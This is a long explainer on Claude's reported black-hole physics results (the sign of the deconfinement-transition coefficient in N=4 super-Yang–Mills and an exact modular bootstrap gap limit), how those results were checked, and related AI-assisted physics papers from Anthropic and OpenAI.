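News reports traced Claude's problem to 2003 without naming its authors. EconoTimes described a study from that year with two possible outcomes, either two continuous transitions or a single first-order one. Ofer Aharony, Joseph Marsano, Shiraz Minwalla, Kyriakos Papadodimas and Mark Van Raamsdonk set out the same alternatives, so there is little doubt that the study was theirs. They showed that the sign of one coefficient determines which outcome occurs. They wrote that they were already computing it for pure Yang–Mills theory and N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, and hoped to report the result soon.

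Two years later, in *A First Order Deconfinement Transition in Large N Yang-Mills Theory*, Aharony, Marsano and colleagues found b ≈ −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² for pure Yang–Mills theory on a small sphere, so the transition there is abrupt. Computer simulations suggest that it is also abrupt on an infinitely large sphere, where the coupling is strong. The value of b was still unknown for the supersymmetric theory, the one with the well-understood black holes.

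Reed wondered why the calculation was so complex that nobody had finished it. The 2005 paper largely explains why. Physicists calculate the effects of weak interactions with Feynman diagrams, drawings that each show one way particles can influence each other. Each closed loop makes a diagram harder to evaluate, because it adds a sum over all the motions a particle could have. The term au² appears with one loop, but a term with u⁴ needs at least three.

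The coefficient b also has two parts. One comes directly from the three-loop diagrams and can be positive or negative. The other arises because beads that bunch on one side of the ring also push slightly towards a pattern with two bunches on opposite sides. The system adjusts to this pattern, which always lowers the free energy, so this second part is never positive. It requires a separate two-loop calculation. Finding the sign of b requires knowing both parts accurately enough to add them.

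Each step is harder on a sphere than in flat space. Waves on a sphere have a discrete set of patterns, like the tones of a bell, so the calculation has long sums over these patterns where a textbook calculation has integrals. Some individual diagrams give infinite answers that cancel only when all the diagrams are added together. Physicists usually control such infinities by calculating in a number of dimensions slightly different from four, but this is difficult on a sphere. Aharony and colleagues instead left out all waves shorter than a certain length. This breaks the symmetry on which the theory rests, so they had to add terms to restore it. A later two-loop calculation with similar methods reproduced results that other physicists had obtained independently, which supports the approach.

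N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory adds six kinds of scalar particle and four kinds of fermion to the gluons of pure Yang–Mills theory. These particles interact with the gluons and with each other, so there are many more three-loop diagrams. Because b is so small, a mistake in one diagram could give b the wrong sign and therefore lead to the wrong kind of transition.

Nobody could have safely guessed the sign from the 2005 result either, because removing one dimension of space is enough to change the sign. *A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory* reports the same kind of calculation for gluons on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, where the coefficient is 0.00503. Because it is positive, the transition is continuous and a second one follows at a slightly higher temperature.

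### Claude's result

According to EconoTimes, the preprint of 7 November gives the quartic coefficient as

b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ²

The λ² is what one expects from the three-loop calculation. The coefficient is negative, so there is one first-order transition and no intermediate state.

Neither EconoTimes nor Reed names the theory, but it is almost certainly N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory. Of the two announced in 2003, this is the one the 2005 paper left open, and its strongly coupled form has the Hawking–Page transition. Reed also says that physicists found a phase transition in the weakly coupled regime in 1999, the year of Sundborg's paper.

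If the preprint defines b as the earlier papers do, the coefficient is about 2.6 times as large as in pure Yang–Mills theory. It is still so small that at λ = 0.1 the transition takes place only about one part in a million below the Hagedorn temperature. The size hardly matters for the 2003 question, though, because at weak coupling any negative value gives an abrupt transition.

Aharony and colleagues conjectured that deconfinement always corresponds to the formation of a black hole in a theory of strings. If some theory had the intermediate state, that state would then have corresponded to "a strange new type of stable black hole". The result rules this out. With a negative b, a partly bunched arrangement of the beads balances only at the top of the ridge, where the smallest push sends it down one side or the other. This arrangement resembles the ordinary small black hole, which is unstable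 in the same way.

It also means that the theory leaves the confined state below the Hagedorn temperature, so very energetic string states do not dominate in equilibrium at any temperature. If b had been positive, the transition would have happened at the Hagedorn temperature, and its details would have depended on how the number of these states grows with energy.

### From weak to strong coupling

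The transition is now known to be abrupt when λ is very small and when it is very large. The simplest explanation is that it is abrupt for every value in between, so that one could start with the weakly coupled field theory, slowly increase the coupling and reach Hawking and Page's black hole without the transition changing type. If b had been positive, the transition would have been of different types at very small and very large λ, and would have had to change somewhere in between.

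This is good evidence for a continuous connection but does not prove it, because the transition could become gradual at some intermediate coupling and abrupt again at a higher one. Aharony and colleagues were equally careful in 2005 about pure Yang–Mills theory, where the transition is also abrupt at both ends. They called an unbroken line of abrupt transitions the simplest possibility consistent with what physicists knew, but said the actual behavior could be more complicated.

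The two ends also differ greatly in other ways. The figures below use this section's formulas with R = ℓ and, for the ridge at weak coupling, the reported value of b.

| | Very weak coupling | Very strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Transition temperature | 0.380/R | 0.477/R |
| Energy absorbed at the transition | 0.375N²/R | 1.5N²/R |
| Height of the ridge, divided by temperature | 0.000023λ²N² | 0.098N² |
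| Hagedorn temperature | barely above the transition | far above the transition |

The transition temperature changes by only about a quarter and the absorbed energy by a factor of four, but the height of the ridge changes far more. At λ = 0.1 and with 100 colors, the height is about 0.002, so ordinary thermal fluctuations would constantly carry the system across the ridge and blur the transition completely. The height would reach 1 only with more than 2,000 colors. At strong coupling, it is 980 with just 100 colors. A weakly coupled transition is therefore abrupt in the strict sense only if the number of colors is extremely large.

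At strong coupling, the Hagedorn temperature moves even further from the transition temperature. Ekhammar notes that it grows as the fourth root of λ, while the transition stays close to the Hawking–Page temperature. In the gravitational description, the black hole therefore forms far below the Hagedorn temperature. At weak coupling, the Hagedorn and transition temperatures nearly coincide, so strings must play a much larger part on the gravity side.

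Nobody can yet describe the gravitational side in detail, because Einstein's equations do not apply at weak coupling. Claude's result shows that the field theory switches abruptly to a state with an entropy proportional to N². If the duality also holds at weak coupling, that state must have a gravitational counterpart, which physicists may reasonably call a black hole. The calculation does not show that this counterpart has a horizon in the usual sense, or how large the horizon would be. It also does not describe how a black hole forms, because the partition function concerns systems already in equilibrium.

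Some properties seem to change smoothly between the two extremes. For the hot theory in flat space, *Background Effects on Thermal Free Energy in Conformal Field Theories* (2026) gives the first corrections at both ends. As the coupling λ increases from zero, the ratio of the free energy to its value without interactions first falls as 1 − 3λ/(2π²). As the coupling decreases from infinity, the ratio rises above three quarters. Each correction moves the ratio towards its value at the other extreme, which suggests a gradual decline with no jump. However, the formulas apply at temperatures far above the deconfinement transition, so they cannot exclude unexpected behaviour at the transition itself. Calculations between the two extremes will need a method that depends neither on an expansion in powers of λ nor on Einstein's equations.

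## What was the modular bootstrap problem, and what did Claude establish?

The modular bootstrap is a method for studying two-dimensional field theories that works at any coupling, without an expansion in powers of λ or Einstein's equations. Physicists start from a symmetry that every such theory must have and work out which lists of energy levels are compatible with it. In the opening of its post, Anthropic describes Claude's second result as the exact limit of the simplest version of a technique for testing theories of quantum gravity. That technique is the modular bootstrap, and the simplest version is almost certainly the one that ignores spin.

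This version puts a ceiling on the energy of the lightest new state in a theory. The physicist Simeon Hellerman found the first ceiling in 2009, and others have lowered it since. The exact limit is the lowest ceiling this version can produce. If Claude found that limit, it is probably well above the energy at which black holes begin, so physicists cannot use this version of the method to learn everything they wanted to know about black holes.

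### Swapping the two directions of a torus

In a thermal calculation, the circle of space and the circle of time, of length 1/T, together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Gluing together the opposite edges of a rectangle makes a torus. The mathematical trick that turns time into a circle also removes the difference between time and space, so a physicist can treat either edge of the rectangle as time and must get the same partition function.

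The theory is conformal, so only the shape of the rectangle matters. If t is the length of the time circle divided by the length of the space circle, then

Z(t) = Z(1/t)

The simplest bootstrap uses this part of modular invariance. Temperature falls as t grows, so the equation relates low temperatures to high ones.

The Monster theory, named after an enormous symmetry group, shows how strong the connection is. Waves on a circle can run clockwise or counterclockwise, each direction has its own central charge, and the Monster theory is the best-known theory in which both are 24. Its partition function is 82,226,709,504 at both t = 2 and t = 1/2. At t = 2, the state of lowest energy accounts for 99.9995 percent of that total. At t = 1/2, it accounts for only about 535, and the other 82 billion comes from states with more energy.

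The same reasoning works for any theory. At low temperatures the ground state dominates the partition function, and its contribution depends only on c. The swap then determines the partition function at high temperatures, which gives the approximate number of high-energy states. John Cardy derived a formula for this number in 1986, and it gave the entropy of 2,513 in the earlier example with c = 1,200.

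In three-dimensional gravity, hot radiation and a black hole are two ways of filling in the same torus. With radiation, the space circle shrinks to a point in the interior, and with a black hole, the time circle does. Swapping the circles therefore turns one solution into the other. The two solutions have equal free energies at t = 1, where the torus is square, and the Hawking–Page transition occurs there.

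### Which states count as new

The scaling dimension Δ of a disturbance determines how quickly its effects fade with distance. Doubling the distance between two points makes the connection between them 4^Δ times weaker, so a fourfold weakening means that Δ is 1. Each type of disturbance also corresponds to a state of the theory on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the energy of the state is

E = Δ − c/12

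The ground state has Δ = 0 and therefore an energy of −c/12.

Every two-dimensional conformal field theory has an infinite set of symmetries, the Virasoro symmetries, which generate most of its states from others. They build a tower of states from a single state at the bottom, called a primary. In the gravitational description, the rest of the tower is the same object as the primary, with ripples running around the edge of space. The gap is the dimension of the lightest primary above the ground state.

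Black holes start at a definite dimension. With the anti-de Sitter length ℓ set to 1, a black hole without rotation has a horizon radius r given by

r² = 12Δ/c − 1

For Δ = 0 the right-hand side is −1, which corresponds to empty space. For Δ between 0 and c/12 it is still negative, and the state is a particle. In three dimensions a particle cuts a wedge out of space and leaves a cone, like the paper cone described earlier. Half of the full angle is left at Δ = c/16, and none is left at Δ = c/12, where black holes begin. A small quantum correction shifts this threshold to (c − 1)/12, which is 1.92 for a central charge of 24.

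### Hellerman's bound for a central charge of 24

Hellerman's argument uses only the swap and the fact that a theory cannot have a negative number of states. The first step is to divide the partition function by a known factor that accounts for the towers, so that only primaries remain. A primary with dimension Δ then contributes

√t · e^(−2πtx), where x = Δ − (c − 1)/12

The ground state contributes

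√t · e^(2πt(c−1)/12) · (1 − e^(−2πt))²

The last factor appears because the ground state is the same all the way around the circle, so its tower has fewer states than the others.

The sum of all these contributions is still the same at t and 1/t. Plotted against the logarithm of t, it forms a curve that is symmetric about t = 1, so the curve's slope and third derivative must both be zero there.

Writing y for 2πx, a single primary contributes e^(−y) times the following amounts:

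slope: ½ − y

third derivative: −y³ + 4.5y² − 3.25y + 0.125

For c = 24, the ground state's third derivative is 194.7 times its slope. Subtracting 194.7 times the total slope from the total third derivative therefore removes the ground state from the calculation. The result must still be zero, because both totals are. After a change of sign, each remaining primary contributes e^(−y) times

P = y³ − 4.5y² − 191.4y + 97.2

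| Dimension Δ | P |
|---|---|
| 1 | 859 |
| 2 | −4 |
| 3 | −1,099 |
| 4 | −937 |
| 5 | 1,971 |
| 6 | 9,112 |

Suppose a theory's lightest new primary has dimension 5. P is positive there and at every higher dimension, and e^(−y) is always positive. The total is therefore above zero however many primaries the theory has at each level, so the theory cannot exist.

P is negative only between Δ = 2.00 and Δ = 4.47. Every theory that satisfies Hellerman's assumptions must have at least one primary in this range, so the gap can be at most 4.47. The black hole threshold, 1.92, is less than half of that.

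The same calculation works for any central charge c above 1, and the gap is always below c/6 + 0.474. When c is large, the c/6 arises because the ground state is about c/12 below the threshold and the swap forces at least one primary to be no more than about c/12 above it.

Hellerman assumed that a theory has no symmetries of this kind beyond the Virasoro ones. *Universal Bounds on Operator Dimensions in General 2D Conformal Field Theories* (2015) drops this assumption and finds bounds that grow with c in the same way. It also extends them to the next few primaries and interprets them as limits on the masses of the lightest objects in a theory of gravity. For large c, Hellerman's bound means that an object must exist with a mass of at most 1/(4G) above empty space. The lightest black hole has a mass of 1/(8G), half that limit.

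### Does pure gravity exist in three dimensions?

Physicists would like to lower the bound to the black hole threshold because of a theory called pure gravity, which describes a three-dimensional spacetime without matter. Einstein's equations allow no gravitational waves inside such a spacetime, so the theory contains only black holes and ripples at the edge. It would be the simplest theory of quantum gravity, but nobody knows whether a consistent version exists.

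If pure gravity is a consistent quantum theory, its field theory has a ground state, no other primaries up to a dimension of about c/12, and a great many above that. An upper bound on this gap below c/12 would rule the theory out. A bound of exactly c/12 would allow it, but no theory could then have a larger gap than pure gravity. That would help the search for the theory, since the bootstrap equations often determine the entire list of levels for a theory with the largest possible gap.

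The Monster theory is one candidate for a central charge of 24, and Witten suggested in 2007 that it describes pure gravity. Its lightest new primaries have dimension 2, just above the threshold of 1.92, and there are 196,883 of them for each direction around the circle. The natural logarithm of that number is 12.19, close to the entropy of 4π, or 12.57, that the area formula predicts. This agreement is surprising because quantum effects should be large in such a small universe.

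Later that year Alexander Maloney and Witten tried a direct approach for general c, adding up the contributions of all the smooth spacetimes they knew how to include. The result could not be the partition function of an ordinary quantum theory, because the energies formed a continuous range and the number of states was sometimes negative. Other physicists have since proposed repairs, such as adding particles that make the space around them cone-shaped, but a theory with such particles is no longer pure gravity.

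A bound of c/12 would also have shown that small black holes are unavoidable. Suppose a theory with c = 1,200 had a gap of 120. The threshold is about 100, so the lightest new object would be a black hole with a horizon radius of 0.45, and all the smaller ones would be missing. Nothing in Einstein's equations explains why they would be. If physicists could exclude such a theory using only the swap, they would have derived a fact about black holes without using gravity.

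### From c/6 to c/9.1

Hellerman used two derivatives, and the obvious improvement is to use more. The fifth, seventh and all higher odd derivatives must also vanish at t = 1, and each one gives more freedom in designing a test like P. A computer can search for the combination that gives the lowest bound.

Daniel Friedan and Christoph Keller did this in 2013 and found better bounds for moderate values of c. For very large c, however, any fixed number of derivatives gives a bound of c/6 again, so improving on it requires more and more derivatives as c grows. Scott Collier, Ying-Hsuan Lin and Xi Yin estimated in 2016 that the best possible bound would be between c/9 and c/12.

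Two results from 2019 were still the best at large c in October 2026, according to Eric Perlmutter's *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*. One is a proof that the gap is at most about c/8.5. The other is a numerical estimate that puts the bound at c/9.1. Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Thomas Hartman and Amirhossein Tajdini obtained it by computing the bound up to large c with a much faster algorithm and extrapolating.

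The table compares the results for c = 1,200, keeping only the part that grows with c. The last column gives the horizon radius of a black hole with that dimension, in units of ℓ.

| | Gap at large c | For c = 1,200 | Horizon radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerman's bound | c/6 | 200 | 1 |
| Best proof before November 2026 | c/8.5 | 141 | 0.64 |
| Numerical estimate | c/9.1 | 132 | 0.56 |
| Black hole threshold | c/12 | 100 | 0 |

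Hellerman's bound corresponds to a black hole with a radius of exactly ℓ, the one that forms at the Hawking–Page transition. The bound matches this black hole because the argument uses only what happens very close to t = 1, where the transition occurs.

Hartman, Dalimil Mazáč and Leonardo Rastelli proved the c/8.5 bound using an unexpected connection to geometry. Mathematicians had long used similar test functions to limit how much of a space equal spheres can fill without overlapping. For field theories with certain extra symmetries, the two problems are the same, and a central charge of c corresponds to spheres in 2c dimensions. Maryna Viazovska found a perfect test function for 8 dimensions in 2016, and for 24 dimensions with four colleagues soon afterwards. These functions also give exact limits on the gap, which are 1 at c = 4 and 2 at c = 12. For large c, physicists had only bounds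 and extrapolations.

### The exact limit

Anthropic's description fits this gap well. The version of the bootstrap described so far is the simplest because it uses only rectangular tori, so it doesn't account for how much each state rotates, and because it allows fractional numbers of states. Its limit at large c was the obvious open problem, and large c is also where the comparison with gravity makes sense.

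The claim that Claude solved this particular problem is inferred from Anthropic's wording. The word "exact" also suggests a proven formula, since a numerical value had existed for seven years. If the inference is correct, the answer can't be above c/8.5, and it should be close to c/9.1 unless the 2019 extrapolation was misleading.

Finding an exact limit takes two arguments. The first uses a test function that is positive for every dimension above the proposed limit, as P is above 4.47, to prove that no theory has a larger gap. The second uses a list of dimensions, each with a positive number of states, that has the proposed gap and satisfies Z(t) = Z(1/t) exactly. This list proves that no better test function exists, because any test that excluded it would contradict the symmetry. Hellerman's calculation gives only the first argument, so it left open how much lower the bound could go.

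OpenAI has worked on a closely related mathematical problem. It concerns functions that are zero at the origin, equal to minus their own Fourier transform, and never negative beyond a certain distance. The goal is to find how short this distance can be. The problem also arises in the bootstrap without spin, where the distance controls the gap. OpenAI's walkthrough of what appears to be the same problem covers both halves of the argument and gives an exact threshold, using test functions derived from the Gaussian bell curve. Exact answers to this type of question are therefore within reach of current AI systems. Claude's problem is harder in one respect if it concerns theories with only the Virasoro symmetries, because the ground state then enters the equations differently from every other state.

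A limit near c/9.1 would mean that the simplest bootstrap can never lower its bound to the black hole threshold. For c = 1,200, gaps between about 100 and 132 would pass every test of this type, however many derivatives were used. Theories with such gaps may still not exist, because the list of levels that proves the limit need not belong to a real theory. It may contain half a state at one level and 3.7 at another. The limit also leaves the question of pure gravity open, since a bound of 132 allows pure gravity's gap of about 100.

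The result would still help researchers in the field, who could stop refining tests based on temperature alone. If a bound of c/12 is true, its proof has to use something the simplest version ignores.

### What the simplest version ignores

Spin is one such ingredient. Twisting the torus before gluing the last pair of edges takes spin into account and gives many more equations. Collier, Lin and Yin found numerically that these equations lower the bound at moderate c, but their results did not establish how much of the improvement remains when c is very large.

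Another is the requirement that the number of states at each level be a whole number, which can make a large difference when c is small. *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (November 2026) studies theories with a central charge slightly above 1. Nobody knows whether such theories exist, and the smallest known central charge above 1 is 8/7. At c = 1.003, the usual method limits the gap to 0.5005, and requiring whole numbers lowers that limit to 0.041. The requirement may help much less at large c, where the levels above the threshold contain so many states that rounding to a whole number changes little.

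It is also possible that c/12 is not the true bound. Perlmutter points out that physicists believed in it because every theory of gravity in three dimensions should have black holes from the threshold upward. But some field theories have so much special structure that they may not correspond to ordinary gravity, in which case the argument does not apply to them. Gravity may also describe only averages over many field theories.

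Theories of c free fields on a lattice provide some evidence for this. A calculation resembling the one for gravity gives them a gap of about c/17.1, and mathematicians have proved that this is the typical gap. The best upper bound on the gap is much higher, about c/9.8. If the general case is similar, Einstein's equations predict the gap of a typical theory, and a few exceptional theories could have a larger one.

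Perlmutter therefore asks the narrower question of how large the gap can be in a theory whose energy levels look like those of a black hole. Physicists expect black holes to be chaotic, and the levels of chaotic systems usually resemble those of large random matrices. Such levels repel each other, so the number in any interval stays very close to the average. Perlmutter takes two hypothetical theories with the same states up to the threshold and subtracts one partition function from the other. The difference contains only heavy states and still has the full symmetry of the torus. Its associated L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, leads to an equation connecting the lowest of these states to the fluctuations of the levels above.

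With random-matrix fluctuations, the gap can exceed (c − 1)/12 only by an amount that becomes negligible compared with c as c grows. Physicists had expected this result from gravity, except that the proof allows one exceptional value of the gap at each large central charge. Perlmutter does not rule out these exceptions, but shows that where one occurs, any other gap can exceed (c − 1)/12 by at most a multiple of (ln c)².

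## How did Claude reach the two results, and how were they checked?

Physicists had stated both problems precisely before Claude worked on them. *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition* (2003) stated the first problem. In both cases, Claude had a good deal of published work to build on.

A clear target also makes an answer easier to check. When physicists argued later in November over an AI-assisted OpenAI paper that proposed a new theory of quantum gravity, they disagreed largely about what would count as success.

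### A research group made of copies

In the research group Reed described for the phase transition calculation, each copy of Claude is a separate run of the same model with its own instructions. One copy can split a long calculation into parts, give them to the others and compare their results. Claude did almost every piece alone, but people also contributed. Neither Reed nor EconoTimes gives the number of copies, the running time or the cost.

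Anthropic gave such figures for an earlier result in pure mathematics, from August 2026, and they illustrate how a group like this can work. The Riemann zeta function is zero at infinitely many points, which encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, is the conjecture that all the important ones lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and an unreleased research version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent.

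Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude for a real attempt at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and this time it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and compared their formulas with known zeros thousands of times. Some copies refereed the work of others. Once they had a proof, copies looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published it.

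Sumner's messages contained no mathematics and were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", but without them Claude might well have stopped after the 650 failures. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At the $40 per million that Anthropic set in November for Fable 5.2's output, these would cost $1,240, plus the charge for the text the model read.

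A calculation with many Feynman diagrams suits this arrangement because the copies can work on different diagrams at the same time. A copy that has not seen an earlier attempt also has to work out the answer independently, so it is less likely to repeat a slip from that attempt. But all the copies have the same training, so if the model has learned a wrong formula or misreads a convention in an old paper, sixty copies may well make the same mistake.

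### Testing the coefficient

EconoTimes reported two checks of b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ². In the first, a physicist compared it with several known cases, which means changing the problem until it becomes one that someone else has already solved.

Pure Yang–Mills theory is the obvious known case. Without the scalars and fermions, and at a temperature of 0.759/R, the coefficient should equal the −5.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ² that Aharony and colleagues found in 2005. A program that has a wrong gluon diagram, or cuts off the sums over waves on the sphere too early, would almost certainly give a different value. However, this test does not cover diagrams that contain scalars or fermions, which are the new part of the problem.

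Another known case does involve them. Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich showed in 2004 that weak interactions raise the theory's Hagedorn temperature by a fraction λ/(8π²), or 0.13 percent at λ = 0.1. They added up small shifts in the energies of the theory's states, without using diagrams on a sphere. Claude's calculation has to give the same shift, because the Hagedorn temperature is where the coefficient a reaches zero. This check would catch a wrong strength for the interaction between scalars and fermions, but not a mistake in a three-loop diagram, because the shift depends only on two-loop diagrams.

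Another test reaches three loops. In 2005 physicists found a modified partition function for this theory, in which fermion states count negatively and each state has an extra weight for its rotation and charges. With the right weights, the effects of the interactions cancel completely at any coupling strength. A three-loop calculation of this sum must therefore show no dependence on λ, and a single missing diagram would usually spoil the cancellation. EconoTimes does not list the cases the physicist used, and these three cases differ considerably in how much they would reveal.

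The other check was a second Claude calculation by a different method. Different methods divide up the same quantity in different ways, so a term missing from one may have no counterpart in the other. Agreement by chance is also unlikely, because two unrelated wrong answers of similar size would match in sign and three digits only about once in 1,800 tries.

This check is less likely to catch mistakes that both calculations share. Claude did both, and both needed the same starting definitions. The check is also weaker if Claude could see the first answer during the second calculation, because a model that knows the expected number may stop looking for errors once it reaches that number, as people sometimes do.

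Some shared mistakes would not change the conclusion. If both calculations had used a coupling twice as large as the usual λ, b would be wrong by a factor of four but still negative. If both had left out the part of b that comes from beads bunching on opposite sides of the ring, b would also still be negative, because that part is never positive and including it could only lower b. Had b come out positive, the same omission could have led to the wrong kind of transition. The errors that could still overturn the result are overestimating the size of the bunching part and a mistake in the three-loop diagrams.

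### Testing an exact limit

If Claude's second result is the largest gap that the spinless bootstrap allows, it should rest on a proof, which readers can check without knowing how anyone found it.

The function P from Hellerman's argument is a small example of this. Finding a good test function may take a long search, but checking P takes a few minutes. P is a cubic with a positive leading term, so it stays positive beyond its largest root, and substituting Δ = 4.47 gives a value very close to zero. The function that proves an exact limit is probably far more complicated, but checking it still means showing that it is never negative above the proposed gap.

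Numerical tests help with this but can miss things. The function (Δ − 5.5)² − 0.01 is negative between 5.4 and 5.6. Somebody who evaluates it only at whole numbers gets 0.24 or more and may conclude that it is always positive. A finer grid would find this dip, but any grid can miss a dip narrow enough to fall between its points.

The second half of the argument, a list of levels with exactly the proposed gap, helps guard against errors in the first. Take c = 1,200 again. If a test function seems to limit the gap to 125, but a list with a gap of 130 satisfies the swap symmetry, one of the two must be wrong. If the test function gives 135 and the list 130, both can be right, but the exact limit is somewhere in between and still unknown. The two numbers have to match to establish the exact limit, and two separate errors are unlikely to produce a match by accident. The limit also has to fit earlier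 work. Here, a value above 141 would contradict the proof from 2019.

Formalizing the proof would catch gaps that a referee might miss. Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, wrote a formal version of the zeta function result for the proof checker Lean.

Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one physicists care about. In the bootstrap, for example, the ground state's contribution contains the factor (1 − e^(−2πt))². If someone left out the square when entering the problem, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong equation, so someone who knows the field has to read the definitions. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the zeta function paper and wrote a shorter version of the proof for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

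Anthropic posted both black hole preprints on Hexagon, a repository for mathematics, theoretical computer science and related fields. Every submission to Hexagon goes through automatic screening and a human moderator, but acceptance is not a judgment of whether a paper is correct or new, which is left to readers. EconoTimes and Reed quote no physicist outside Anthropic, and neither covers the checks on the bootstrap result.

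### Nine loops for about $1,000

Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, did assess a related Claude calculation from two months earlier. In August 2026 he mentioned several longstanding problems in theoretical physics on a blog and promised to take notice if an AI solved some of them. People at Anthropic read the post and chose one, and Claude had solved it about a month later. Von Hippel described the work in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic.

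The problem was to calculate a scattering amplitude, which determines how likely particles are to collide and fly apart in a particular way, accurate to nine loops in N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory. This is almost certainly the same theory as in Claude's phase transition calculation. Von Hippel wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation it required. Progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it, so computation "felt more solid" to von Hippel.

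By that distinction, Claude's two black hole problems differ in kind. The phase transition resembles the nine-loop problem, because physicists knew what to calculate but had not managed to finish. Finding an exact bootstrap limit required a new argument, because more computing would only have added digits to the estimate.

The number of loops is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing the nine-loop calculation with the three-loop calculation for the phase transition. In flat space at zero temperature, supersymmetry restricts the amplitudes so strongly that physicists can avoid the diagrams. They write down the most general form the answer could take, with many unknown coefficients, and then find the coefficients from conditions the answer must satisfy. Heat breaks supersymmetry because bosons and fermions behave differently around the circle of time, so this shortcut is not available for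 the phase transition.

*It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel's post on the blog 4gravitons, reports that Anthropic spent roughly $1,000. At least 90 percent of the computing cost was for running the language model, so the physics calculation itself cost about $100 or less. The published method was enough, though von Hippel had expected the calculation to need so much computing power that only a new technique would make it possible.

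For comparison, von Hippel cited the $15 million that OpenAI paid to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The nine-loop problem was much easier, in von Hippel's view, and solving it was a significant next step in an existing research program. The solution is therefore good evidence of what a theoretical physicist can now do with $1,000, but weak evidence about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

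There are fairly good reasons to trust the answer. Another group obtained most of the result around the same time with much less help from AI, so physicists can compare the two. Amplitudes in this theory must also match independent predictions when two particles travel almost parallel.

Von Hippel had not seen the model's logs to check Anthropic's account of how Claude did the work, and had accepted payment for the guest post at an ordinary rate for journalism. But von Hippel had signed no agreement with Anthropic, and the company could suggest only light edits. Anthropic had also used a publicly available version of Claude, so other scientists would soon try similar problems and discover any exaggeration.

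If the internal model in the preprint was Fable 5.2, the same argument has applied to the black hole results since the model was released on 9 November. Anyone with the older papers and a modest budget can ask it to calculate b. The test is meaningful only if the model cannot look up the preprint.

Anthropic contacted Lance Dixon, a leading expert on these amplitudes, only after Claude had solved the problem. Von Hippel had expected the company to talk to an academic before trying, as AI companies had usually done with problems of this kind. He felt "more than a little blindsided" and told Anthropic to approach one of the scientists involved before tackling any other problem from the blog post.

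The Hawking–Page calculation raises a similar question, since the physicists who first proposed it had announced in 2003 that they were working on it. Claude's number can be used to answer a question about black holes only because those physicists had worked out what its sign would mean.

### An entropy formula from OpenAI

Another AI-assisted paper in November was about the formula for a black hole's entropy. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, worked on it for several months with the language model GPT-6 Astra and used about 400 million tokens, according to *GPT-6 против Claude* ("GPT-6 versus Claude"), an article on the Russian technology site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026). At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens for reading and $40 for writing, that would cost between $3,200 and $16,000.

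Chandrasekaran is the paper's only author. He wrote that he developed a number of the proofs and calculations in constant dialogue with the model, but did not say which tasks it had solved or how independently. The division of labor is therefore less clear than in the zeta function case, where Anthropic published the transcripts.

The theory starts from light rays that spread in all directions from a flash and could meet again at a later event. The region between the two events, called a causal diamond, contains every point that a signal from the flash can reach and from which a signal can still reach the later event. Chandrasekaran built a quantum description of gravity on the boundaries of such regions, without assuming a fixed geometry of spacetime.

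He then tested it with several calculations. The amplitude for creating and annihilating a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity, was finite, whereas an approximate method gives infinity. At low energies he recovered Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction. He also derived the Bekenstein–Hawking formula and, for large non-rotating black holes, a further term proportional to the logarithm of the horizon's area. Its coefficient agrees with one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a completely different method.

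The agreement with Sen is the most impressive of these tests, because a faulty calculation would be unlikely to give the right coefficient of the logarithm. The correction itself is too small for astronomers to measure. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the main term in the entropy is about 10⁷⁷, while the logarithm is about 180.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that the theory is correct. Sen's coefficient depends only on the massless particles at low energies, in this case gravitons. Any quantum theory that reduces to ordinary gravity without matter at large distances should reproduce it, even if it describes the microscopic structure of spacetime quite differently. Physicists have also known the main formula since the 1970s, so a theorist can choose starting assumptions that lead to it. For the phase transition, by contrast, nobody knew the sign of b in advance.

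Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who has developed a rival approach in which spacetime is not quantum, examined the paper and found several mathematical problems. He used his own Claude-based AI agents to check the calculations and to list 21 known problems with the mathematical approach Chandrasekaran had chosen. By their count, Chandrasekaran solved one relatively small problem, avoided seven, tried to remove six through his starting assumptions and did not address the other seven. Oppenheim concedes that the agents may have got some details wrong, but he considers the paper's main conclusions insufficiently supported. Antipov reports no reply from Chandrasekaran.

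A second calculation could expose an algebraic mistake, but the two physicists could agree on every line and still disagree about whether the six assumptions are reasonable. Experiments cannot settle the dispute yet either. The theory so far describes four-dimensional spacetime without matter, and Chandrasekaran has not yet derived a new prediction that would distinguish it from its competitors.

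## Have the Tübingen researchers' methods been used on real black holes?

Since 2021, Jakob Macke, who leads the research group Machine Learning in Science in Tübingen, has co-authored studies that estimate the masses, spins and positions of real merging black holes from their gravitational waves. The studies use a family of neural networks called DINGO (Deep Inference for Gravitational-wave Observations). Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, who wrote the Anthropic post of 6 November with Macke, did not co-write the main DINGO papers.

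DINGO and Claude are separate neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. DINGO was trained on simulated gravitational waves instead of text, so it can only analyze mergers. The first DINGO paper appeared in June 2021, almost two years before Anthropic released the first Claude.

### What a merger signal contains

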